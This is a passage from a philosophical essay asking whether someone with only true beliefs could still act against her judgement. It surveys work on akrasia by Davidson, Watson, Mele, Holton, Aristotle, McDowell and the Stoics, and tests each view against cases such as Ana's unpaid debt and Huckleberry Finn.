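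If Davidson is right, Sam can't mean this. At most he thinks that his reasons, taken together, favour stopping, and he hasn't drawn the conclusion. But nothing in the story suggests that he is waiting for more evidence, as Poirot might be. Henden describes two related objections. The first is that a clear-eyed akratic would sincerely deny that drinking was better, so Davidson has to say that he is mistaken about his own opinion. The second is that Davidson makes the akratic's thinking absurd. Someone who held that all the evidence makes it more probable that smoking causes cancer, and concluded that it probably doesn't, would strike us as a lunatic. Sam seems to reason perfectly well, and his mistake seems to be that he drinks anyway.

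A follower of Socrates could still say that Sam changes his mind each time he drinks and changes it back when he talks to his friend. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, takes this suggestion seriously, because what people say about themselves isn't obviously better evidence of their judgement than what they do. He answers it with the example of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told her scandalous stories about the marriage. The lawyer knows that gossiping would be unfair to the client and could end her own career, and she has often resisted the temptation. At a party she finally tells one of the stories and regrets it at once.

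If she changed her mind, she gave up a firm and well-founded judgement for reasons she could easily see were bad, and took it up again a moment later, without learning anything new either time. Tenenbaum says that this would be at least as irrational as acting against her judgement, and a more complicated explanation. That is a strong reply to Penner, who also explained the cookie case as a change of mind, because that explanation was supposed to spare us from saying that people act irrationally.

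The lawyer may have had a lapse and not been thinking about her duty to her client when she started to speak. Sam can't have had that kind of lapse, since he says what would be best while holding the glass. Together, the two cases make clear-eyed akrasia hard to deny, though they don't prove that it happens.

Tenenbaum also notices that his argument works best when the person's judgement is stable and well supported. We can more easily believe that someone acted against what she *knew* to be best than against what she merely believed, because a poorly supported belief might have changed. Socrates expected the opposite. In the *Meno* he valued knowledge for its stability, but the more stable a judgement is, the harder it is to explain bad conduct by saying that the person no longer held it.

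### Weakness and compulsion

Suppose Sam really judges that he should stop drinking, and still judges this as he drinks. We still have to explain how he differs from an addict who can't help drinking. The usual answer is that Sam could have resisted. In 1977 Gary Watson asked why someone who could have resisted didn't.

Watson says that if Sam chose not to resist, he changed his judgement and is reckless rather than weak. If he tried too little because he thought more effort wasn't worth making, he also changed his judgement, because thinking it best to stop includes thinking that stopping is worth the effort. If he tried too little because he underestimated how hard he would have to try, his fault was a mistake rather than weakness. Watson concludes that Sam was unable to resist.

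On Watson's view, weak people and compulsive people are equally unable to do what they judge best at the time. He distinguishes them by how much self-control we can fairly expect of people. A compulsive desire would defeat even normal self-control, whereas a weak person gives in to a desire he could have resisted if he had developed normal self-control. We blame him for not developing it.

Ana fits Watson's argument unusually well because, with all true beliefs, she can't underestimate the effort or think that it isn't worth making. If she takes the trip anyway, Watson would say that she couldn't help it. She then wouldn't be akratic, because akrasia is free by definition, but Socrates would still be wrong to think that her knowledge was enough. Watson's account of blame is less convincing in her case. If she has had all true beliefs for years, she has long known that she ought to build up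 her self-control. Either she was unable to do that too, and we can't blame her for failing, or she freely neglected what she judged best, which is the akrasia that Watson doubts.

Mele thinks that Watson is too quick to infer a change of judgement, because a person can decide that an act is best without deciding to do it. He imagines a smoker, Joe, who concludes on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit by midnight. When his partner asks whether that is his resolution, Joe says "Not yet", because he still has to decide to quit. If someone in Joe's position lights another cigarette, he hasn't gone back on a decision to quit, because he hasn't made that decision.

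Other people do make the choice and then abandon it. Mele describes a boy called Alex who judges it best to cut his palm at once, so that he and a friend can become blood brothers. He chooses to do it but stops as the knife nears his skin, because he hates the idea of cutting himself. He hasn't changed his mind about what is best, and he is upset with himself for losing his nerve. Later he succeeds by looking away. Watson would have to show that this story makes no sense, but it seems to make sense. In *Akrasia and self-control*, Wall (2009) also argues that people can choose not to carry out a judgement without giving it up.

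Mele explains such cases by saying that the strength of a desire may not match the value a person places on its object. We judge what is best largely by evaluating the things we want. But a desire also grows stronger when its object is close, or when we picture it vividly or dwell on it, and this needn't make us think better of the object. After an evening of looking at photographs of the beach, Ana might want the trip more than she wants to repay, while still judging it worse, and P2 would then be false.

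Ana could also have looked away from the beach. Mele points out that people can weaken a desire by turning their attention elsewhere, by promising themselves a reward for resisting, or by picturing a slice of chocolate pie as a slab of chewing tobacco. He thinks few desires are irresistible, because ordinary people have many such methods. If Ana had all true beliefs, she would know which method worked best on her. But she would still have to use one, and she might want to keep looking at the beach.

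Critics of this kind of account, including Sarah Buss and Tenenbaum, suspect that it reduces weakness to compulsion. If a desire far out of proportion to her judgement causes Ana to book the trip, she may seem unable to resist it. This worry is serious for someone who watches in horror as her hand moves towards the button, but less so for Ana on an ordinary evening. If her strongest desire had been to repay, it would have caused her to repay in the same way, and few people would say she was compelled to repay. The objection that strong desires as such take away freedom would apply to free action in general, not just to akrasia.

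Mele can also avoid Hare's comparison with the round stone. Michael Smith proposed a weaker connection between judgement and motivation, which Tappolet mentions as worth exploring: a person who judges an act best is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Picking up the wrong stone isn't irrational, but Sam's drinking is. If judgement and motivation are connected only in this way, then to show that Ana must repay, Socrates has to show that someone with all true beliefs must also be fully rational, and not only believe, as she certainly would, that she ought to be.

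### Resolutions and deliberation

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have confused akrasia with weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but keeps eating it, which makes him akratic. If he has often vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steak, he is also weak-willed. But if he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop and never will, "weak-willed" seems the wrong word, even though his behaviour is odd and perhaps culpable.

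Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Breaking a resolution can be sensible, as when a man who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, drinks after one day. People can be weak-willed without being akratic, because a new desire may change their judgement along with their resolution.

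Tenenbaum doubts that resolutions matter so much. If a man with a drinking problem judges that he should never drink, but has a beer at a party, he seems to Tenenbaum irrational in the same way whether or not he ever made a resolution. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, likewise treats akrasia as the basic failure, and regards a broken resolution as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. Holton at first claimed that his account captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but he gave up that claim after running experiments with Joshua May. In *What in the World Is Weakness of Will?*, they conclude that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster, and that several factors affect whether people apply it.

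The distinction is still useful for Ana. If she had resolved to send the money and then broke her resolution, she couldn't excuse herself by deciding that the trip was better after all, since that belief would be false. She would have to fail while still believing that sending the money was better, which wouldn't help her friend. Alison McIntyre thinks this is usually the more rational way to fail, and calls remaining clear-headed in such a moment "a modest accomplishment".

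Having only true beliefs could even make it harder to keep a resolution. Holton considers a smoker who wants to quit but also wants each cigarette as it comes, and knows that no single one will do much harm. She might refuse the next cigarette if she believed that otherwise she would never stop. But many people stop only after several attempts, so that belief may well be false, in which case a smoker with only true beliefs would lack it. Holton uses this case to question theories that explain resolve by beliefs and desires alone. He thinks people also need willpower, as a separate faculty. If he is right, two people could have the same beliefs and desires, yet only one might keep her resolution.

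Campos objects instead that the modern debate treats akrasia as a series of isolated episodes. On Davidson's definition, a dieter who slips at the odd dinner party and one who slips every day differ only in how often they slip, although the second dieter's problem has become part of who he is. The criticism is fair if the aim is to understand weak people, but a single free act against a true judgement would still refute Socrates.

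On Tamar Schapiro's account, the weak-willed person makes no mistake in deliberating. *Feeling Like It* (2021) examines "the moment of drama", when someone feels like doing something but hasn't decided whether to do it. According to Schapiro, the feeling comes from an instinctive part of us, an "inner animal", which has begun to respond before we have made up our minds. We then have to decide what to do about it, but the weak-willed person gives up her role as the one who decides and lets herself behave as if she were only the animal. Schapiro calls this bad faith, because nobody can really stop being responsible for what she does.

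On this view, Ana could still hold her true judgement when she takes the trip, but she would have stopped using it to guide what she does. This fits someone who has a third drink without thinking about it, but it fits Ana less well if she compares flights, checks the weather and picks a hotel, which all take thought. Schapiro could say that Ana reasons about the trip while refusing to consider whether to take it. But then Ana is still deliberating to some extent, and Schapiro would need to explain why she refuses to consider the one question whose answer she already believes. Schapiro's account also leaves it unclear whether weak-willed behaviour is fully an action. If it isn't, it doesn't meet Davidson's definition of akrasia, which covers only what people do intentionally.

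### Huckleberry Finn

In the cases so far, the person's judgement was correct and they would have done better to follow it. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains the best-known example of the opposite case, where the judgement is wrong and the person does better by acting against it. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slavery is right, and he becomes convinced that he must turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters he finds that he can't. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and keeps them away by making them think the man is his father and has smallpox.

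Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) introduced Huck's case to philosophers as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. From Huck's own point of view he is weak, but readers approve of what he does. McIntyre and Nomy Arpaly further conclude that akrasia isn't always irrational. Huck's judgement rested mainly on his idea of a slave owner's property rights and ignored his friendship with Jim, so it left out much of what mattered. Arpaly adds the example of Emily, a chemistry student who has always thought she should finish her doctorate. She is restless and sad, her talents lie elsewhere, and one day she quits on impulse. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because quitting fits far more of her beliefs and desires than staying. In Arpaly's view, a person's best judgement is "just another belief". Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's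 thinking is faulty, however well things turn out, because she ignored her own conclusion.

Huck may not be akratic. Tenenbaum asks why we should say that Huck judged it best, all things considered, to betray Jim, when he did the right thing for the right reasons. Huck's troubled thoughts suggest that he made this judgement, but his conduct suggests that he didn't, and neither is clearly better evidence. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton supports this doubt by citing Twain's introduction to his public readings of the episode, in which Twain said that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". Holton thinks Twain is describing a boy who already half recognises his loyalty to Jim as a moral motive, and who doesn't believe that protecting Jim is simply wrong.

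However we read Huck, Ana can't use Arpaly's defence. Her judgement that she should repay takes account of everything that matters and fits every other truth she believes, so if she acts against it, she both does wrong and reasons badly. Huck's feelings saved him from a mistaken judgement, but Ana has no mistaken judgement to be saved from. Huck did right because he cared about Jim, even though he was wrong about slavery. With a correct opinion, he could have protected Jim without the struggle. Ana already judges correctly that she should repay, and she may still want the trip more than she wants her friend to be all right.

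## What virtue adds to true belief

Aristotle would say that Ana has nothing left to learn about the debt and that the problem is her character. He thought that people reliably act well only if they have the right desires as well as the right beliefs, and he accepted the common view that people can do what they think they shouldn't. But his explanation of how this happens is closer to Socrates's view than one would expect.

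### Four characters

Aristotle compares four kinds of people in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He is concerned mainly with the pleasures of food, drink and sex, so Austin's ice-cream bombe is a good example. Suppose four diners have each eaten their segment, and one segment is left for a guest who is late.

| Character | Thinks he should take the guest's segment | Wants it | Takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
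| Virtuous | No | No | No |
| Continent | No | Yes | No |
| Akratic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vicious | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The vicious diner thinks he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him. He needn't want the ice cream very much. Aristotle thinks worse of people who go to excess with only a slight appetite, because they might do worse with a strong one.

The virtuous, continent and akratic diners all believe they should leave the segment alone, but the akratic diner eats it. So this belief can't distinguish the akratic diner from the other two. A person with all true beliefs couldn't be vicious in Aristotle's sense, because the vicious are wrong about what to pursue. Going by the table alone, she could be virtuous, continent or akratic.

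Aristotle compares the akratic to a city that passes good laws but doesn't use them, and the vicious man to a city that uses its laws but has bad ones. He calls the akratic "half-wicked", and he thinks akratic people are curable because they regret what they did. An objection is that the vicious man should be easier to cure, since someone who pursues pleasure out of conviction could be argued out of it, whereas the akratic already accepts the argument. In the words of a proverb of the time, "when water chokes, what can one wash it down with?" Aristotle replies that the vicious man's conviction comes from the sort of person he is, so argument won't change it. The akratic still has the right aim, which Aristotle calls the best thing in him.

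Akrasia in Aristotle's sense is narrower than in Davidson's. Erginel (2016) explains in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics* that it must involve bodily pleasure and go against a correct judgement. A man who wrongly believes that fish is bad for him, and can't resist the grilled salmon, is akratic only in a qualified sense. So is Ana, if the view from the hotel is what tempts her. But her judgement is correct, and Aristotle's explanation of how people give in doesn't seem to depend on what tempts them.

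Aristotle discusses a case like Huckleberry Finn's. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus can't go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle praises him and denies that he is akratic, because the pleasure he acted for, that of telling the truth, was noble.

### Knowledge a person has but doesn't use

Aristotle says Socrates' denial of akrasia "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since people who give in to temptation evidently don't think beforehand that they should. But he keeps the idea that ignorance is involved, and asks what kind of ignorance it could be.

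Some of Aristotle's contemporaries proposed, as a compromise, that pleasure can overcome opinion but never knowledge. Aristotle answers that some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know, so calling the akratic's state "opinion" explains nothing. This is a good reply if knowledge is supposed to resist temptation because people hold it more confidently. In the *Meno*, though, Socrates says that knowledge lasts because the knower has worked out the reasons for it, and someone can be very confident without having done that.

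Aristotle's explanation of akrasia starts from the fact that we say a person "knows" something even when he isn't using the knowledge. *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control* (Müller, 2015) gives the example of Vrinda, who decides not to drink at a party because she has to drive afterwards. She then becomes absorbed in a conversation and absent-mindedly pours herself a glass of wine.

A person can also use one part of what she knows and not another. To act on the universal premise "dry food is good for every human being", she must recognise that *this* food is dry. Müller changes the story so that Vrinda, having forgotten that she is driving tonight, drinks her wine while fiercely arguing that nobody should drink before driving. Like Perry's shopper with the torn sack, she has a correct general belief but doesn't apply it to herself. Socrates could accept both versions of the story, because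 both are lapses. He would expect Vrinda to put the glass down as soon as she remembered.

Aristotle then describes a condition in which a person both has knowledge and, in a way, doesn't have it. People who are asleep, mad or drunk are in this condition, and he thinks akratic people are too, because anger and sexual desire change the body and can even bring on fits of madness. The akratic may still *say* that he is doing wrong, but Aristotle thinks this doesn't prove that he knows it, and compares him to an actor on a stage. Drunks can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Beginners can string together the phrases of a science before they understand it, because knowledge has to become part of a person and "that takes time".

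If Aristotle is right, Bratman's Sam may say over his wine that it would be best to stop and understand this no better than a drunk understands the Empedocles he recites. But a question or two will usually show whether someone understands what he is saying. If Sam can explain why he needs a clear head tomorrow and work out how little sleep he will get, he understands his remark far better than the drunk understands Empedocles, even though he keeps drinking.

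### The sweet things

Aristotle next looks at the causes of akratic action. He explains ordinary action with what scholars call a practical syllogism. If a man believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this is sweet, he must taste it at once, provided that he can and nothing prevents him. An akratic person has more going on in him:

- He has a universal belief that forbids him to taste. Aristotle doesn't spell it out, but Erginel suggests "all sweet things are bad for health".
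- He believes that everything sweet is pleasant.
- He believes that this is sweet, and this belief is active.
- He happens to have an appetite for sweet things.

His first belief counts against tasting, but his appetite moves him towards the sweet, and he eats it. Aristotle says that the man acts, in a sense, under the influence of reason and belief, and that the belief he acts on doesn't in itself conflict with his better judgement. A thing can be both pleasant and bad for you. Only his appetite conflicts with his judgement. On this account, animals can't be akratic because they have no universal beliefs for their appetites to oppose.

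True beliefs can guide Ana's wrong action at every step. She correctly believes that the trip would be pleasant and that this button books it. An appetite for the trip is enough to turn those beliefs into a booking, unless something stops her.

At the end of the chapter, Aristotle says that while the passion lasts, the akratic either lacks the last *protasis* (a Greek word that can mean "premise" or "proposition") or has it only as a drunk has the verses he recites. This *protasis* concerns something the person perceives, and it determines what he does. So, Aristotle says, "the position that Socrates sought to establish actually seems to result". Passion drags about only perceptual knowledge, which concerns the thing in front of us, and not knowledge in the strict sense, which is universal.

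This concession falls short of what Socrates wanted, because Aristotle allows that someone can know perfectly well that sweets are bad for him and still eat the one in front of him. Socrates thinks people give in because they are ignorant, whereas Aristotle thinks appetite causes the akratic's ignorance. Aristotle still holds that the akratic acts voluntarily and is to blame.

### What the akratic lacks

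Scholars have argued for centuries about what the akratic's ignorance consists in. Someone with all true beliefs couldn't be akratic in Aristotle's sense if the akratic lacks a belief, but perhaps could be if the akratic has the belief and only grasps it badly.

On the traditional, "intellectualist" reading, which Wiggins and David Bostock defend, the akratic is unaware that what he is doing is wrong. They take the last *protasis* to be the particular premise "this is sweet". They also think that the conclusion of a practical syllogism is an action, so an akratic who doesn't leave the sweet alone never reached the conclusion that he should.

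This reading has several problems. Aristotle has just said that the belief "this is sweet" is active. One could reply that the akratic uses it only in thinking about pleasure, but Müller finds it mysterious how that could happen. Someone who has decided against a dish because it is deep-fried may also want it for that reason, and he can hardly notice that it is deep-fried only when thinking about how it will taste. If he didn't notice, he wouldn't be eating deep-fried food voluntarily. The reading also seems to leave out temptation as people experience it. *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion* (Moss 2009) quotes W. D. Ross's complaint that such an account "says nothing of a moral struggle". Aristotle describes such a struggle elsewhere, comparing akratic people to patients with paralysed limbs who decide to move right and find themselves moving left.

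Other scholars, including David Charles and Sarah Broadie, think Aristotle allows for clear-eyed akrasia. They can take the last *protasis* to be the conclusion, "I should not eat this", which the akratic reaches but fails to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia* describes a version of this view in which the akratic's "ignorance" is just his failure to act. Aristotle would then be saying only that nobody counts as having practical knowledge unless he acts on it.

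This version is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's remark that the akratic's ignorance later dissolves and he regains his knowledge, as people do when they sober up. A person can't regain an action he failed to perform. Erginel adds that Aristotle calls it "strange" for someone to act wrongly while using his knowledge. If using the knowledge just meant acting on it, this would be a contradiction, and "strange" would be much too weak a word.

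Erginel defends a position between the two. He agrees that the last *protasis* is the conclusion, and thinks that weak akratic people, who deliberate but don't stick to their decision, do reach it. But while they act, they grasp it no better than the drunk grasps the verses he recites. Impetuous people never deliberate, so they don't reach the conclusion. Erginel replies to Ross that Aristotle uses "akratic" for a lasting trait of character, so when Aristotle says that akratic people struggle, he needn't mean that they struggle during the act. A man on a diet may struggle over a slice of chocolate cake, stop grasping why he shouldn't have it, eat it, and regret it afterwards.

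Moss explains how a struggle could end this way. In *De Anima*, his book on the soul, Aristotle describes some conflicts as between reason and *phantasia*, the capacity by which things appear to us in a certain way. The sun looks a foot across even to people who believe it is enormous. In the same way, Moss argues, a pleasure close at hand can appear good without qualification to someone who judges that it isn't. Appetite follows the appearance, and rational desire follows the judgement. On her reading, appetite wins by driving out the knowledge on which the rational desire depends, never by overpowering that desire directly.

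Socrates also compared temptation to an optical illusion, but he didn't explain why the illusion would deceive someone who had measured correctly. On Moss's reading, Aristotle answers that passion can disable the capacity to measure.

Müller agrees that akratic people act on appearances, but he thinks passion disables their reason as a whole, and that the appearances needn't be distorted. He uses Aristotle's example of seeming to see a man called Coriscus. Someone awake who has just watched Coriscus leave town will reject the appearance, but a dreamer accepts it because he isn't checking it against anything. An akratic person likewise accepts how a pleasure appears to her without checking it. She still has all her information and can report it, but she can't hold a belief *because of* the reasons for it, so those reasons don't motivate her. Müller thinks the passage about sweet things describes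 her before she gives in, when she can still see that she should refuse.

One might object that people often give in to temptation calmly, as Austin did with his ice cream. Müller replies that even a mild appetite may make a person lose control if she has never trained herself to resist, just as a careless crew may lose a boat in a mild storm.

He also allows that someone in this state can act cleverly, relying on experience. But Ana may do more than that. Suppose she rejects a suspiciously cheap flight because she remembers that the airline has gone bankrupt, then books a different one a minute later. She has refused to accept an appearance for a reason, as the waking man did with Coriscus, so her reason can't have stopped working altogether. Erginel's view fits her better, since he thinks passion can cloud a person's grasp of one conclusion and leave the rest of her thinking clear. But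 if the only sign that her grasp has clouded is that she books the trip, his explanation has the same weakness as Penner's claim that the man in the kitchen changed his mind.

On this reading, Aristotle thinks Ana won't take the trip if she is using all her true beliefs as she pays, with a full grasp of each. If she only holds them, she can take it without having any false beliefs, because passion can weaken her grasp of a belief without replacing it with a false one.

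### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what use it is to know which acts are good. Knowing medicine doesn't make anyone healthier, and if the virtues are states of character, knowing about them might not make anyone act better. To answer, he introduces cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to whatever aim a person has. A thief may be as clever as a doctor, but cleverness deserves praise only when the aim is noble, and is "mere smartness" when the aim is bad.

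Practical wisdom needs both cleverness and a good aim. Aristotle says that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes us take the right means. Reasoning about action always starts from some view of the end, such as "what is best is of such and such a nature". He claims that the true starting point "is not evident except to the good man", because wicked people are deceived about it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

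Aristotle supports this by comparing practical judgement with geometry. Pleasure and pain don't distort anyone's judgement about the angles of a triangle, but they can keep a person from seeing what he should aim at. He also observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians but lack practical wisdom, which takes experience of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make people healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

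Virtue in turn needs practical wisdom. Children and animals can be naturally brave or generous, but these qualities do harm without understanding, just as a strong man who can't see may fall badly. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was right that there is no virtue without practical wisdom, but wrong that the virtues are simply forms of it.

Good judgement and good feelings can depend on each other without circularity if people acquire them together. A naturally generous child gives too much or to the wrong people, learns from what happens, and comes to care about what her gifts do for others. Her judgement and feelings improve each other, and neither has to be complete before the other begins to develop.

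The akratic poses a more serious problem. Aristotle says that he isn't virtuous but that his principle survives, so he still has the right view of the end. A person can therefore have a true belief about what is best without full virtue. Aristotle could answer that this belief isn't yet *evident* to the akratic, who may have accepted it from his parents, or owe it to a naturally decent disposition, without seeing for himself why it is true. That answer is reasonable, but it turns the claim in Book 6 into one about insight rather than belief, and the akratic still has all the beliefs he needs.

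Aristotle gives two reasons why a practically wise person can't be akratic, although a clever one can. One is that practical wisdom requires virtue of character, and virtuous people don't have the bad appetites that akratic people give in to. The other is that someone is practically wise "not only by knowing what to do but by being able to do it". Socrates could welcome this result, since it means that passion never overcomes one kind of knowledge. But on the first reason, the wise person avoids akrasia because of the condition of her desires, so Ana could have every true belief and be very clever without being practically wise.

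### Silenced reasons

The virtuous diner and the continent diner believe the same thing about the last segment, and both leave it alone. In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) and "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argued that such people see the situation differently. He was defending the Socratic idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge. On his view, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity, rather like perception, to what situations require of her.

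McDowell thinks that a continent person weighs reasons against each other. If a continent Ana counts keeping faith with her friend as 5 and the trip as 3, she repays the money but still feels drawn to the trip. A virtuous Ana doesn't weigh the two. She knows that the sea would be warm and that she would enjoy it, and on another night this would be a good reason to go. Tonight, with the rent due, she doesn't count it as a reason at all. In McDowell's terms, the requirement to repay her friend silences the attractions of the trip, whereas for the continent Ana it only outweighs them.

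A father with concert tickets learns that his daughter is in hospital. He probably doesn't weigh the concert against visiting her. He may enjoy music as much as ever and still not see the concert as a reason not to go to her. Most people have had a similar experience.

If virtuous people see things this way, the continent and the akratic don't fully share their view. McDowell says desire clouds the attention of both, so they see less clearly what the situation requires. Erginel gives a similar account of the akratic, but McDowell's also covers the continent, who behave well.

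Aristotle's account of the brave man is hard to reconcile with this view. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that the more virtuous and happy a man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because his life is most worth living and he knows what he is losing. McDowell can reply that the brave man grieves over the loss without feeling tempted to run from battle. That seems possible, but then virtue doesn't silence everything, because the brave man still sees his life as a great good and minds losing it.

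Talk of silencing can conflate two claims. The first is that the pleasure of the trip gives Ana no reason to go tonight. If that is true, the continent Ana, who counts the pleasure as 3, has made a mistake that a person with all true beliefs wouldn't make. The second is that the pleasure doesn't attract her, which doesn't follow from the first. Barry's monk denied that sexual pleasure gave him any reason for action, but he still wanted it. To get from true belief to virtue, McDowell needs to show that nobody could fully see that a pleasure gives them no reason to act and still feel drawn to it.

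### Is "knowledge suffices" true by definition?

Critics suspect that he can show this only by definition, counting anyone who acts badly, or even feels tempted, as not having seen the situation clearly. If they are right, we would learn no more about people from the claim that those who see clearly act well than from Hare's definition of "ought" or the ideal of knowledge that Pasnau found in the *Protagoras*.

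The charge would fail if we could tell who sees clearly without first looking at what they do or want. For example, a person who sees what kindness requires will notice that a guest has gone quiet before anyone points it out. She can say what upset him, and which joke would help and which would make things worse. She can also judge new cases that don't resemble the old ones. An observer could test for these abilities first, and then see whether people who do well on the tests also act kindly.

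Tested like this, the claim is a factual one about people, but it is probably false. A confidence trickster may notice loneliness faster than most kind people do, and a skilled bully knows exactly which remark will hurt. McDowell would say that they don't see another person's distress as a reason to help. But the trickster may well believe that it is a reason and still not be moved by it. If McDowell insists that the trickster can't really see it as a reason unless it moves him, the claim is true by definition again.

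A better reply is that we distinguish knowing something from having taken it in, and we don't define the difference by one particular action. A widow may know that her husband is dead and still lay the table for two. When the fact later sinks in, it changes what she expects, remembers and talks about, as well as what she does. Failing to take in a friend's need could also show up in many ways, so it isn't empty to say that some wrongdoers haven't taken in what they know. Much ordinary selfishness may be like this. But this doesn't show that *every* wrongdoer is like the widow, and the trickster is a strong candidate for an exception.

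The same charge applies to one of Aristotle's two reasons for denying that a wise person can be akratic. If being able to act is part of what "practical wisdom" means, it is no surprise that the wise act. His other reason is that a wise person has well-trained desires. Upbringing can change someone's appetites, and we can often see the change before a temptation arrives, for example in what she enjoys and what bores her. The claim that people with well-trained desires don't give in is therefore a substantive one. But it attributes their good behaviour to virtue, not to true belief alone.

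### Could someone without virtue believe everything the virtuous believe?

McDowell has a strong argument that no one could have all true beliefs about what they ought to do and lack virtue. He points out that nobody has managed to write down what kindness requires as a set of rules. A kind person sometimes tells a painful truth and sometimes keeps quiet, and we have no formula for when to do which. She judges new cases correctly because she cares about what they have in common with old ones, which is how they affect people. Someone who didn't care could memorise a thousand of her verdicts and still guess wrongly about the next one, because he wouldn't see the pattern. Aristotle's beginners, who can repeat the phrases of a science, would be in the same position. If McDowell is right, the case we have been imagining, in which Ana has all these true beliefs but lacks virtue, is impossible.

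The trickster already casts some doubt on this, because he has to predict what will comfort people in new cases. He might do it by imagining a kind person's point of view without sharing it, as a novelist does with characters quite unlike herself. He could also ask a kind friend what kindness requires each time and believe her. His beliefs would then match hers, though they would depend on her virtue.

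McDowell's argument is also about how people *acquire* these beliefs, and it doesn't follow that they need virtue to keep them. Imagine a nurse who has been kind for twenty years and whose judgement everyone on the ward trusts, but who stops caring after a long winter of night shifts. She notices before her colleagues do that a patient is frightened and wants company. She knows that ten minutes at his bedside would calm him and believes that she ought to go, but she stays in her chair even though she has the time.

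A defender of McDowell could say that exhaustion has dulled her perception, so that she no longer sees the patient's fear as she used to. That would be true in many real cases, but this nurse hasn't missed anything. If a student asked her what the patient needed, she would give the same answer as in the autumn, for the same reasons, and she would be right.

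## Whether desires can fit or fail to fit reality

The exhausted nurse believes everything she should about the frightened patient, but she would still rather stay in her chair. One could call this preference a mistake, because his fear matters more than ten minutes' rest and her desires don't reflect that. On this view, which we can call the alignment claim, being moral consists in having desires that fit reality. If the claim is true, and desires fit reality whenever beliefs do, then Socrates is right. But if desires can fail to fit reality even when every belief is true, the nurse and Ana need more than true beliefs to be moral.

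Whether a desire can fit reality depends largely on what "fit" means. A desire might fit reality because its object actually happens, or because it is as strong as its object is valuable. Some philosophers have instead applied the idea of fit to conduct, and held that people act rightly when they don't deny any facts by their actions.

### Wishing for what happens

The Stoic Epictetus gives the simplest version of the idea that desires should fit reality. In *The Handbook*, he advises people to "wish the things which happen to be as they are", which he says will give them a tranquil life. Elsewhere in the book, he compares life to a stop on a sea voyage. A passenger who goes ashore for water may pick up a shellfish, but when the captain calls he must drop it and run to the ship. Epictetus says we should be just as ready to leave a wife or child.

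This is a poor account of morality, though it may be good advice for bearing a loss. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, mentions the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women typically rated their own health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew they could expect less health care than the men, and had become content with poorer health. A neighbour who went on demanding a clinic would have desires that fitted her situation less well, but she would not be a worse person for it.

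Epictetus has a partial answer. In *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, Elizabeth Carter's translation of the same book, he counts "whatever are our own actions" among the things in our power, along with our opinions and desires. Ana therefore can't treat her unpaid debt as fate, because paying it is up to her. But other people's injustice isn't up to her, so apparently she should wish it to be as it is. A Stoic can say that she may still act against it, since her actions are in her power, but she would then be working for a result she isn't supposed to wish for.

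The advice also doesn't help her choose between repaying and taking the trip. If she wants the trip and goes, her desire matches what happens just as well as if she had wanted to repay and repaid. Archelaus, who took the throne of Macedonia by murder, wanted only what was possible and got it.

### Passions as false judgements

The Stoic theory of emotion makes this advice less strange. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, held that passions are judgements. Fear is the judgement that something bad is coming and that it is right to shrink from it. Appetite is the judgement that something good is coming and that it is right to reach for it. Distress and pleasure are similar judgements about what is already present. The Stoics also held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. They thought health and money were usually worth choosing, but did not count them as goods.

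If all this is true, Ana's craving for the trip contains the false judgement that the trip is a good, and a person with only true beliefs couldn't have the craving. Alignment would follow directly from true belief. The Stoics explained inner conflict much as Penner did, as rapid switching between judgements. In his *Discourses*, Epictetus discusses Euripides' Medea, who says that she knows what evil she is about to do to her children but that her anger is stronger. He replies that she thinks revenge will profit her more than saving them. He says she wouldn't do it if someone showed her clearly that she was deceived.

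Grief is a problem for this theory. According to the physician Galen, Chrysippus himself noticed that grief subsides with time even though the mourner still thinks that something bad has happened. He could say that the mourner has given up the other half of the judgement, that it is right to be downcast. That may be true of some people, but a widow who weeps less after a year needn't have changed her mind about whether weeping is appropriate. Fear can also outlast the judgement that is supposed to constitute it, as when a passenger who is convinced that flying is safe still grips the armrest.

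The Stoic list of goods causes a different difficulty. If losing one's home isn't bad, the friend's fear about the rent is as mistaken as Ana's craving, and so is any pity Ana feels for her. The Stoics accepted this and counted pity among the passions. They would say Ana should repay her friend because it is just. She could do so without being moved by her friend's fear, but most people would think that someone who saw the friend's situation accurately would be sorry about it.

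### Acts that deny the truth

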